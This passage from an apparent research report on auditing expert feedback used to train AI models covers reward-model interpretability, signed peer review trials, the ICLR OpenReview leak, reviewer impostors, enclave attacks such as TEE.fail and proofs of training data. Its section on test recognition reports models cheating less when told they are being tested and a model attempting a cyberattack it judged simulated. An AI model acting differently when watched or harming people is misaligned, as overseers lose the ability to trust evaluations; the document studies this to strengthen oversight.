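They also found that raters for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Chehbouni and colleagues had audited by hand, tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty. If the cardiologists did the same, the model might learn to sound confident when it should ask about a patient's kidneys.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to express the raters' preferences as a short list of written principles. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that could explain the choice, for example "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and tests how well each one reproduces the raters' choices. The aim is to find the list c, with at most n principles, that maximises

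agreement(p₀, p_M(c))

where p₀ is the raters' original choices and p_M(c) is the choices that a language model M makes when it follows the list.

In one test, the researchers reversed the labels in a set of human comparisons, so that the worse answer counted as preferred. A language model given principles derived from 65 of these comparisons matched 66% of the reversed labels on new comparisons, versus 27% without the principles. Deriving principles from comparisons also reveals biases. In one dataset, the principle of choosing the answer with a numbered list matched the raters' choices in 73% of the comparisons where it applied.

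Neither method can prove why people chose as they did. Movva and colleagues found that raters in one dataset strongly disfavoured answers that mentioned environmental sustainability, apparently because it was irrelevant to the questions. Findeis and colleagues note that several lists of principles may fit the same data equally well, and that a short list loses detail.

The methods are also particularly weak for auditing medical feedback. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers because their method uses numerical summaries of text, which are unlikely to capture correctness. Their method might reveal that the cardiologists preferred cautious answers, but probably not that they had approved the wrong dose.

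Both methods need the preference data that a developer wants to keep private. The part of Movva and colleagues' analysis that identifies what the raters had a chance to judge doesn't require the raters' choices, but it still requires the answers. If all 100 answers about heart drugs mentioned kidney function, for example, nobody could tell from the cardiologists' marks whether they cared about it.

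Examining a reward model can make the original feedback unnecessary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a separate public set of comparisons to identify features that raise or lower a reward model's scores. One feature responded to text about privacy and respect. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) instead builds a reward model from 20 parts that specialise in different kinds of request, but training it still requires preference data. Movva and colleagues describe work by Christian and colleagues (2025), who searched for the words that reward models score highest as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This method requires only the ability to submit answers for scoring, though Movva and colleagues question how far the results apply to ordinary prompts.

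A tester could use the same kind of access to check drug doses. She would submit pairs of answers that differ only in the dose and see whether the correct one scored higher, without learning anything about the cardiologists. But developers usually keep their reward models private too, so she would need the company's cooperation. Another limitation is that the scores would reflect what the reward model had learned, which may differ from what the cardiologists meant.

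### When the model recognises a test

Testers assume that a model behaves the same way with them as with its users. If the model detects a test and behaves better than usual, testers may learn little from a good result about what patients will encounter.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing little about how, or how much, those choices changed.

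*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt identified the task as a test of behaviour. The rates for the earlier Fable 5.1 were 57% without that statement and 53% with it. The post describes these results as very tentative.

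A drop of that size would make a clean test result much less reassuring. Suppose a faulty model misbehaves in 20% of ordinary conversations, but in only 4% of those it recognises as tests. If it misbehaved at the 20% rate in tests too, its chance of getting through 50 test conversations without misbehaving would be about 1 in 70,000 (0.8⁵⁰). If it recognised every conversation as a test, that chance would be about 13% (0.96⁵⁰).

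Monitoring the model in use, for instance by having a second model review its actions and written reasoning, could catch some of what a test misses. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, based on tests of models before their release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

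Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI test. In their replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. They still advise testers to treat bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence of a fault.

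A model's ability to recognise tests probably matters less for wrong doses than for misconduct. A model that learned the wrong dose from mistaken labels has no correct dose to give when it recognises a test, and a tester's short question about a heart drug looks much like a patient's. Recognition matters more if the cardiologists' feedback led the model to flatter users or hide its uncertainty, because the model could behave better for testers than for patients.

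Reading the feedback would avoid this problem but would not guarantee a safe model. Training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

### Which faults in the cardiologists' feedback would show

The table applies these findings to faults that could occur in the cardiologists' feedback. It assumes that testers can use the finished model but can't see the marks, the instructions or the reward model.

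| Fault | Would a test of the model reveal it? |
|---|---|
| All nine relied on an outdated guideline for a common drug | Probably, if the tester's cardiologist uses the current guideline |
| The developer loaded a draft rubric that favoured the wrong dose | Probably, if the draft changed many answers |
| The instructions ignored patients with failing kidneys | Only if the tester asks about such patients |
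| Most answers marked unsafe concerned elderly women | Yes, if the tester varies the patient's age and sex and compares refusals |
| The developer dropped two strict cardiologists, which changed three labels | Probably not, as three labels may not noticeably change the model |
| One person marked under two pseudonyms | No |
| A language model did one cardiologist's marking | No, although a tester might notice any resulting errors |

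The model's answers could be entirely correct despite the last two faults, because it may have learned the right doses from medical textbooks before the developer hired anyone. A perfect score would then be good for patients, but it would not confirm the company's statement that nine cardiologists had checked the answers.

A wrong answer is also hard to trace to its cause. If the developer provides saved versions of the model from before and after it trained on the feedback, the tester can ask both the same questions. If the earlier version gives the right dose and the later one does not, the fault probably arose during that training. But the comparison won't show whether the cause was careless cardiologists, a badly worded instruction, the removal of two panel members or a faulty grader. The developer would need to know the cause to fix the problem, and the tester would have to ask for the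 records to find it.

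## Whether experts judge differently when their names can be known

When an AI gives a wrong dose, the records of its training feedback may identify particular cardiologists, and someone must then decide who may learn their names. Defenders of confidentiality expect experts who can be named to soften their judgments or refuse the work, while supporters of disclosure expect them to take more care. Medical journals have tested both predictions on peer reviewers, but not on people who judge AI answers.

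### Trials of signed reviews

In early 1998, the medical journal The BMJ sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers. It asked one, chosen at random, to be identified to the authors, and kept the other anonymous. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports that 44 of the 125 people asked to be named declined to review, compared with 29 of the 125 promised anonymity. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is 0.2 to 24 percentage points, so the true effect could be trivial or large. Only nine of the 44 said they declined mainly because they opposed signed reviewing.

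For a trial published in 2000, the British Journal of Psychiatry asked 322 reviewers to take part, and 245 agreed. Over 18 months, the journal randomly assigned 408 of their reviews to be signed or unsigned. The signed reviews were more courteous, scoring 4.51 out of 5 for tone, against 4.27 for the unsigned ones. The journal also scored 57 reviews by people who had refused to take part, and these were worse than either group's. Requiring reviewers to sign might therefore drive away some of the weaker ones. However, the participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them try harder.

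The BMJ later tested whether reviewers who already signed their reviews for authors would behave differently if the public might read them. After reviewers had agreed to take part, the journal told half of them that their signed review might appear online, and none of those told withdrew (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might…*).

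| | The BMJ, 1999 | British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | The BMJ, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Named to authors v anonymous | Named to authors v anonymous | Possibly named online v named to authors only |
| Sample analysed | 113 papers, 226 reviews | 358 reviews | 471 papers, one review each |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.09 v 3.06 | 3.35 v 3.14 | 3.40 v 3.36 |
| Recommendations | 56% v 51% for publication | 18% v 33% for rejection | 62% v 57% for acceptance |
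| Time spent | Similar | About 24 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |
| Refusals | 35% v 23% | 24% refused or did not reply | 54% v 55%, before reviewers knew their group |

The editors who scored the reviews for quality did not know which group any review belonged to. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.4 points would not matter to an editor, and none of the three trials found a difference of 0.4 points or more. Both differences in recommendations at the BMJ could easily be due to chance.

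The 2010 paper links online publication to a high refusal rate, since 568 of the 1,039 reviewers approached declined. That figure is weak evidence that publicity deterred them, because the journal had no comparable group to whom it had not mentioned publication. Van Rooyen and colleagues report that 262 of the people approached first about each paper declined, of whom 188 were too busy or did not reply. However, the invitation described the study, so the reviewers most worried about publicity may have declined before the comparison began.

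These trials also did not measure whether the reviews were correct, which matters most for a drug dose. The BMJ's scoring system assessed qualities such as whether a review discussed the paper's methods and supported its criticisms, but a review could score well and still be wrong. The closest evidence on accuracy is an earlier trial, cited by van Rooyen and colleagues, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Those whose names would go to the authors were no better at finding its errors.

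### More care, or more leniency?

Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found seven randomised trials of signed reviewing in biomedical journals and combined their results, leaving out the BMJ's 2010 trial because both of its groups signed. Naming reviewers raised the quality of their reviews by 0.14 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, given the spread of scores in the BMJ's 1999 trial. It made little difference whether the authors or only the other reviewers would see the name.

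The effect on recommendations was larger. Naming reviewers multiplied the odds that they would recommend rejection by 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.94. Suppose the same ratio applied to the nine cardiologists, who anonymously would mark 20% of answers unsafe. The odds of an unsafe mark would fall from 0.25 to 0.14, and the share of unsafe marks to

0.14 / (1 + 0.14) ≈ 12%

About 110 of the 900 marks would then be "unsafe" instead of 180. If the missing 70 were correct warnings, patients would be worse off.

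But rejection rates varied a good deal between trials, and a lower rate doesn't prove that reviewers were afraid to criticize, since some anonymous reviewers may be too harsh. None of the trials tested whether the papers that named reviewers chose not to reject were good. *The present and future of peer review*, a general survey of reforms, notes that the fear of less critical reviews has not been confirmed empirically. It also predicts that fear of retaliation will affect junior researchers and those at less prestigious institutions most. A young cardiologist might hesitate to mark an answer unsafe if it followed a guideline written by her head of department.

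To look for retaliation, the BMJ sent out a "yellow card" on which reviewers and authors could confidentially report harm from signed reviewing. It received one report in nearly five years. Some people may not have reported harm, and van Rooyen and colleagues point out that general medicine has so many potential reviewers that feuds are less likely than in a small field. In a computer simulation described in *The academic impact of Open Science*, naming reviewers made reviewing worse when reviewers competed strongly for status, though the simulation's creators called the result highly hypothetical.

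Publishing experts' feedback is a smaller step than naming them. In *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior*, Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues (2019) studied 18,525 reviews at five Elsevier journals before and during a trial of publishing them, and found no significant fall in willingness to review. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used AI to compare reviews from two machine-learning conferences. Reviews from ICLR, which posts them publicly without names, were about 6.5% more correct than those from NeurIPS, which was less open. The conferences differ in other ways, so openness may not be the cause.

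The experts who train AI models also have different people to fear than peer reviewers do. A reviewer who signs a critical report may offend its author. The cardiologists have no author to offend, but they may worry about patients' lawyers, their employers or the company that pays them. Keeping their names from the public doesn't protect them from the company if it already knows who they are.

### The ICLR 2026 leak

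On the morning of November 27, 2025, ICLR's organisers learned that a fault in OpenReview, the platform that ran its reviewing, could reveal the names of authors, reviewers and the area chairs who weigh each paper's reviews and write the assessment behind the decision. OpenReview fixed the fault within about an hour. But according to ICLR's *Response to Security Incident*, people had already copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, which the organisers put at 45% of the conference, and were circulating them online. Early the next day, the organisers found that someone had posted public comments on 600 papers, naming the reviewers of each.

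The organisers initially reported that people might have been exploiting the fault since November 11. ICLR's later *Retrospective* explains that it entered the software at the start of the rebuttal phase, three weeks before the mass copying. Authors answer their reviews during that phase and reviewers can still change their scores, so a reviewer's name was useful to anyone who wanted a paper accepted.

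The organisers soon received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. They also discovered that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. Reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that about 30% of ICLR's decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper changed their overall score by one level.

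The organisers froze the discussion and returned every review and score to its state before the rebuttals, because starting again with new reviewers would have taken too much work. They also gave each paper a new area chair, so that anyone trying to influence the decision would no longer know whom to approach. They had finished both steps by 11 p.m. on November 28. The new chairs read the original reviews and the frozen discussion, then judged how the discussion would probably have ended. They had until January 6 and could consult two colleagues on difficult cases.

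The organisers could do this only because they still had the earlier versions and knew their dates. Suppose the nine cardiologists' names leaked on March 20 while they could still revise their marks, and 30 marks changed over the following week, 25 of them from "unsafe" to "safe". A developer that had kept only the latest marks could not identify those 30. A developer with dated versions could restore the old marks and ask an independent cardiologist about the changes. But restoring all the old marks could also undo honest corrections. At ICLR, authors who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the higher score and had to hope that the new chair would find the discussion just as persuasive.

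ICLR accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers found that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. This finding is reassuring about the conference as a whole but can't show whether any particular paper got the decision it deserved. The organisers also banned ICLR community members who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected those members' papers, though many of the cases involved outsiders.

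The same fault did far less damage at ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for computational linguistics conferences. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that nearly all reviews were already final. ACL Rolling Review replaced the exposed chairs on nine papers as a precaution. A developer that plans to name its experts could likewise wait until nobody can change a mark. This would remove the reason to bribe experts, but not the risk of revenge.

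The ICLR leak is weak evidence about what planned disclosure would do. The reviewers had written under a promise of anonymity, with no chance to decline or choose their words differently, and their names reached people with a stake in the result while the scores could still change. By contrast, *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals* reports that the BMJ names the reviewers of all the research articles it publishes, so its reviewers can know the terms before they accept. The leak also had no comparison group, and because the organisers reset the scores, nobody can say how many reviewers would have given in to pressure. Still, it shows that naming judges can attract threats and bribes when a lot depends on their scores.

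### Reviewers who were someone else

Secrecy can also protect people who should not be judging. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes investigations by OpenReview's staff in 2024 and 2025 that found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. Dishonest researchers signed up under other researchers' names and publication records, then tried to get assigned to review papers they had written themselves. They could do this by expressing interest in a paper or adjusting the false profile to match it. They then gave their own papers good reviews. Some created several false reviewers, and others traded favourable reviews with an accomplice.

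OpenReview had verified an email address for each of the 94 profiles by sending a link for the owner to click. This showed that someone controlled the address, but not who that person was. Of the 94 addresses, 92 belonged to well-regarded universities, and the other two used the domains of institutions that no longer existed. In many cases, the university let members and visitors create extra addresses, and the impostor had chosen one that resembled the name of a real researcher there.

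OpenReview's investigators found the 94 impostor profiles among thousands, according to Retraction Watch (2025). That suggests impostors are a small share of reviewers, but the investigators can count only those they caught. Many conferences also copy reviewer lists from one year to the next, so an impostor who gets onto a list once may receive invitations for years.

The conferences had names for all these reviewers, but the names were false. Publishing them might have exposed some of the fraud, because a real researcher who saw a review she never wrote under her name could have objected. Shah and colleagues mostly recommend better checks before reviewers start work. A platform could require reviewers to sign in through the account they used to submit their published papers, or ask an established researcher to vouch for newcomers. It could also look for duplicate profiles and profiles created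 just before a deadline.

### How data vendors decide who is an expert

Vendors have sometimes done less checking than the conferences. Futurism reported that a former manager at Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, said there were "no background checks whatsoever". Clients asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody verified the contributors' degrees. The manager also recalled Scale AI once adding 800 spammers to the team. This is one person's account of events in 2023 and 2024, and practices may have improved since. Scale AI now advertises "verified domain experts". An auditor would want to know whether "verified" means that someone checked a licence number with a medical board or that the applicant uploaded a diploma.

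For *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota interviewed expert workers on platforms including Surge AI and Outlier. Developers and platforms generally counted people as experts if they had a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant field. Pota found that platforms granted expert status opaquely and withdrew it arbitrarily, though interviews can't establish how common this is. If a platform can remove a cardiologist's expert status without giving a reason, she may hesitate to disagree with its instructions, even if the public never learns her name.

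Some research projects have checked their experts' competence more carefully. *Xpertbench* (2026) required at least three years' practical experience, an examination in the expert's field and a trial task under the project's actual instructions. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited doctoral students who had published as first authors and reviewed papers in their area. It also hid questions with known answers in their work and paid them only if they passed this check. It kept its records anonymous and told participants that it might release their verdicts and reasons without identifying them.

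Hidden questions can separate strong judges from weak ones quite well. Suppose a competent cardiologist gets 90% of them right and an unqualified person gets 60%. If the vendor hides 20 of these questions among the 100 each person answers and requires at least 16 correct, the cardiologist passes about 96% of the time and the unqualified person about 5%. But an unqualified person might also pass by consulting a good language model or paying a real cardiologist to do the work, so testing competence can't replace checking identity.

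Someone can check that the experts are real and qualified without publishing their names. Besides checking licences, the keeper of the identity file could confirm over live video that each cardiologist is the person named on her licence, and repeat this at random during the project. A developer could also print nine famous names on its website without anyone having confirmed that those people did the marking. Publishing names mainly lets outsiders know whom to praise, blame or question. If they only want to know that the experts were real and qualified, verification is more useful.

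### An experiment that would settle it

A developer and a vendor could directly measure the effect of naming experts. For example, they could invite cardiologists to judge drug-dose answers, check every licence in the same way, and randomly give each person one of three promises.

| Group | What the cardiologist is told |
|---|---|
| Public | Your name will appear beside your marks after the project ends |
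| Auditor only | One outside auditor may see your name with your marks, but the developer and the public will not |
| Never disclosed | Nobody will see your name with your marks unless a court orders it |

The promises would have to be true. The developer should not see names in any of the three groups during the work, because differences between the groups might then partly reflect fear of losing the job. Everyone would mark ten answers before learning which promise applied to them. If some then left, the researchers could compare their judging with that of those who stayed, which the BMJ's trials could not do.

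A trial with three groups would need about 225 people in each, or 675 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in refusals as large as the one in the BMJ's 1999 trial. If about 480 of them stayed and each worked for two hours at $200 an hour, they would be paid $192,000 in total. That is less than half the price of what Lambert calls a small contract for preference data.

Those who stayed would judge 20 dangerous answers and 20 safe ones, mixed together. Specialists would have decided the correct marks beforehand. The researchers should count missed dangers and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy score can hide a change in strictness. For example, cardiologists in the never-disclosed group might catch 16 of the 20 dangerous answers and wrongly mark four safe ones as unsafe. If the public group catches 14 and raises two false alarms, both groups get 32 of the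 40 right, but the named cardiologists are more lenient. If the public group instead catches 18 with two false alarms, naming them has made them more careful.

Some answers should also be awkward to criticise, such as one that follows a prominent professor's recommendation or favours a drug whose maker funds many cardiologists. Named experts might judge ordinary dose questions the same way anonymous experts do and become cautious only with these awkward answers.

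The researchers would also need to find out whether participants believed the promise and did the work themselves. ICML, another machine-learning conference, showed in 2026 that a conference can randomly assign rules to reviewers on a large scale. But *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in a survey after the experiment, 22.5% of reviewers forbidden to use language models admitted to using one. If anonymous cardiologists handed more of their marking to a chatbot than named ones did, that would be an important result in itself.

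If the auditor-only group refused no more often than the never-disclosed group and judged just as strictly, developers could no longer cite candour as a reason to keep names from an auditor. They could still cite it as a reason against publishing them if the public group refused more often or missed more dangers. If all three groups behaved alike, developers would need other reasons for secrecy, such as the experts' privacy or their fear of lawsuits.

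The answer may also differ between professions. A banker might worry about being sued by a former employer, and a security specialist might worry about criminals, so the experiment would need to be repeated with each profession. A project lasting a few weeks also couldn't show how cardiologists would behave after a patient's lawyer had used one of their published marks in court.

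## What an enclave's certificate leaves unproved

Cardiologists who don't want even an auditor to see their names beside their marks might accept a counting program that runs in a secure enclave. The enclave's hardware certifies which program ran and what result it produced. But the enclave may be less secure than its makers intend, which would weaken the certificate as evidence, and even a certificate from a perfectly secure enclave may not be enough to answer the auditor's questions.

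### Mistakes in building an enclave

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. To offer AI summaries of those messages, Meta built a system that processes them in enclaves on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. Its April 2026 report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, lists 28 issues. Eight were high-severity and could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, which were minor, and explained why.

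Some of the flaws would have left the certificate valid. WhatsApp's system, for example, read some settings only after the hardware had measured the software. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to run extra code inside the enclave, such as code that copied every message to another server. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain. Trail of Bits advises designers to either measure every piece of data or treat it as potentially hostile.

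The same mistake could undermine an audit of the cardiologists' marks. Suppose the counting program labels an answer unsafe if at least five of the nine cardiologists mark it unsafe, and it reads the number five from a settings file. If the measurement doesn't cover that file, the developer could change the five to a six. Any answer with exactly five unsafe marks would then be labeled safe, and the certificate would still match the approved program.

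WhatsApp's certificates also lacked a fresh random value, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could have reused its certificate indefinitely to pose as a genuine enclave. Meta now ties each certificate to a single connection. The system also relied on the processor's firmware to report its own security updates, and compromised firmware could have reported them falsely. The system now checks the reported updates against a certificate signed by AMD.

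Google's Gemini pilot did not solve the problem of letting outsiders rebuild the enclave's software, and Meta has only partly solved it. Trail of Bits says full reproducibility remains difficult.

Trail of Bits blames the flaws on the way Meta built and deployed the system, but still thinks enclaves can protect private data. It says Meta would have found many of the flaws if it had tested what happens when a component misbehaves. A vote-counting program is much simpler than WhatsApp's system, so it should have fewer places for such mistakes, but a data vendor may not have Meta's security budget.

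### Attackers who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack named after "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

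The worst consequence for an auditor is that the researchers obtained the keys Intel machines use to sign attestations, even from fully updated machines. With such a key, they could certify software that wasn't running in an enclave. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI software on an unprotected graphics chip. "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output," they said, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

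A dishonest developer with such a key could certify that dropping two cardiologists changed no labels when it had changed ten. The developer still couldn't forge the cardiologists' signatures, and a public log would already hold the hash of their marks. An auditor who later obtained the file could therefore recount the votes and expose the lie. Occasional recounts by a person would make a forged certificate much riskier for the developer.

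Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand physical attacks, and Intel took the same position about its own products. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that an update can't change this on existing chips. In *TEE Anchor* (2026), Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

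Engineers have instead worked on ways to prove who controls a machine. Intel now supplies a tool that lets a server's owner sign a statement identifying its processor, so a user can reject certificates from machines with unknown owners. AMD offers something similar, but apparently only to cloud providers. Sakurai, who works for a company that specialises in enclaves, built a version that covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs and adds about five milliseconds to a check on Intel machines. All these methods depend on the owner keeping attackers away from the hardware.

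Defenders of enclaves think large cloud companies protect their hardware well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, which uses enclaves, describes armed guards and biometric checks at Google's data centres. An attacker would have to get equipment past them and install it on a live machine, probably with help from accomplices who might reveal the attack. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain from such an attack.

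These arguments are persuasive when the attacker is a stranger. But in an audit of expert feedback, the developer has the strongest motive to cheat, and it may own the data centre, as Google did in its pilot. Proof that the enclave was in the developer's building wouldn't help the auditor much. She should insist on a data centre whose owner has no stake in the result. That could be difficult, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

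Defenders can also point out that manufacturers patch many flaws. Google reviewed Intel's TDX in 2025, and Intel said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities in the report by the time it was published. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that requires physical access. AMD considered the attack out of scope but released updates for it in December 2025. This record is a reason to trust enclaves against software attacks, but it doesn't address TEE.fail.

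Using enclaves from several manufacturers protects the accuracy of the count better than the secrecy of the marks. Suppose three enclaves count the same votes and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. An attacker who wants a false result without a visible mismatch has to compromise all three, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A thief can steal the marks by compromising any one of them, and the probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, so the risks aren't independent in practice. Multi-party computation would avoid putting the whole file in any one enclave.

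### What a secure enclave still can't show

Even if nobody has tampered with the enclave, its certificate covers only the program and its input data. The table lists what this leaves unproved in the case of the nine cardiologists.

| Left unproved | Possible remedy | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| The nine were qualified | A separate keeper checks their licences before registering their signing keys | Ready to use |
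| They made the judgments themselves | Supervised sessions and hidden test questions | Usable, but can't prove it |
| Nobody withheld judgments before the upload | Registration of every participant in advance, signed closing statements and a public log | Established tools that still need combining for expert feedback |
| The program asks the right questions | The developer commits to its data first, and auditors choose questions later | Research systems |
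| The audited feedback trained the released model | Proof of training data | Tested on small models, with reinforcement learning still largely unsolved |

### Who made the judgments

Cryptography can't remove the need to trust someone about the cardiologists' judgments. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied whether a proof can confirm a conclusion that depends on human judgment without revealing the confidential data behind it. In one of their examples, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, but the employee doesn't want to hand over medical records. The claim to prove is that some private record w exists for which

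D^f(x, w) = 1

Here x is the public conclusion and f stands for the physician's answers. D is a procedure that queries the physician about the record and returns 1 if the answers support the conclusion.

Chiesa and colleagues proved that no method can produce private proofs for every such procedure, even if the method is allowed to take far longer than the procedure itself. The employer could confirm an answer by asking the physician the same question again, but the question may reveal what is in the record. If the physician signs each question and answer together, anyone can check the signature without asking again. Private proofs then exist for every such procedure, given a standard cryptographic assumption.

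This is a good reason to have the cardiologists sign their marks. But Chiesa and colleagues have to assume that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the key private. If a cardiologist lends her key to a junior colleague or signs whatever a chatbot suggests, the signatures are still valid. A signature also doesn't show that its owner knows any cardiology, so the keeper has to check licences first.

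The vendor could ask each cardiologist to re-mark ten answers under supervision and compare the new marks with the ones she signed. If eight of the ten differed, the auditor would have good reason to question her. Two or three differences would mean little, since honest experts also contradict themselves, like the pathologists who often changed their diagnosis of atypia.

### Judgments that never reached the enclave

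The cardiologists' signed closing statements and the published hash of the complete file reveal any later deletion, but someone could still select the panel beforehand.

Suppose the vendor quietly tries out 12 cardiologists, and seven mark an answer unsafe while five mark it safe. The vendor then registers only nine, leaving out three who marked it unsafe. When the nine repeat the task officially and give the same marks, the vote is five to four for "safe". The enclave correctly reports nine registered cardiologists and 900 valid signatures.

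To prevent this, the keeper of the identity file should register everyone the vendor recruits, including people in trial rounds, before they see any of the material. The public log would show the number registered, and the vendor would have to explain why anyone was missing from the final file. The keeper can't register people it never hears about, so every recruit should also have a way to contact the auditor directly. Any of the three rejected cardiologists could then tell the auditor that an unofficial round had taken place.

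### Questions that nobody thought to ask

An approved program can count every vote correctly and still miss the main problem. For example, a program that reports only valid signatures and changed labels won't show whether most of the answers marked unsafe concern elderly women. The auditor may not think to check this until months later, when users complain that the model refuses to answer elderly women.

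ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lets auditors ask questions about a model's training after it has finished. The developer first commits to its training data and the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the committed material. The developer can't change the data after hearing a question, and auditors don't have to foresee every problem.

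Letting auditors ask new questions weakens the protection that a fixed list gives individual experts. An independent reviewer could check each new question against the earlier ones and refuse any combination that would expose one person's marks. An auditor could also test her program on invented files with planted faults, such as one person marking under two pseudonyms, before relying on it. Neither measure would help her find a kind of fault that nobody had thought of.

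### Whether the feedback trained the released model

Matching the certified hash of the final labels to the developer's training record doesn't prove that the developer trained on those labels. The developer writes the record and could list the audited labels but train on others.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier which data produced a model's weights. One of its methods uses the fact that a model temporarily fits an example unusually well just after training on it. A verifier can therefore examine saved versions of the model to test whether it was trained on a particular example. The method suits data that the developer has fixed in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that it doesn't apply to reinforcement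 learning, in which the model produces new answers as it trains.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead describes a system that keeps a signed record of every training step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the step. The system also repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to two billion parameters, and it added at most 19% to the training time of the largest model. The system detected added, removed and swapped data almost every time when the amounts were large enough to affect a model meaningfully. They found that the 2023 method often missed added data.

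A small panel's labels are harder to protect this way. If the system repeats each step with probability p, the chance that it repeats at least one of k falsified steps is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, the chance of repeating at least one of 300 falsified steps is 95%. But the cardiologists' 100 labels might fill only five training steps of 20 labels each, and the chance of repeating any of those five is about 5%. The auditor should therefore ask the developer to repeat every step that used the panel's labels, which would take little computation. The developer could still cancel the labels' effect in other steps, where the 1% rate would apply. Liu and Sharma's working version also relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computer, and they assume the developer can't alter that program.

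Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the developer carried out every step correctly, without that assumption. But according to Liu and Sharma, such methods are usually too slow to be practical, and one needs just under a second per step for a model with only ten million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with adapters, small sets of added weights that a developer can train while leaving the large model unchanged. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that although these proofs hide the data, they reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

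The proof becomes more complicated if the cardiologists' labels train a reward model, whose scores then train the chatbot. The labels are fixed before the reward model's training begins, so existing methods could cover that stage. Proving the next stage requires evidence that the scores came from that reward model. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built a system that proves this for reward models with one to eight billion parameters. Each proof takes 50 to 206 seconds to produce and two to five seconds to check. Liao and colleagues don't claim that the proof shows the reward model is unbiased or well trained.

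At 50 seconds each, proofs for a million scores would take about 19 months if the developer produced them one after another. Proofs for 1,000 scores that the auditor picked at random would take about 14 hours. If 0.5% of all the scores came from a different reward model, that sample would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

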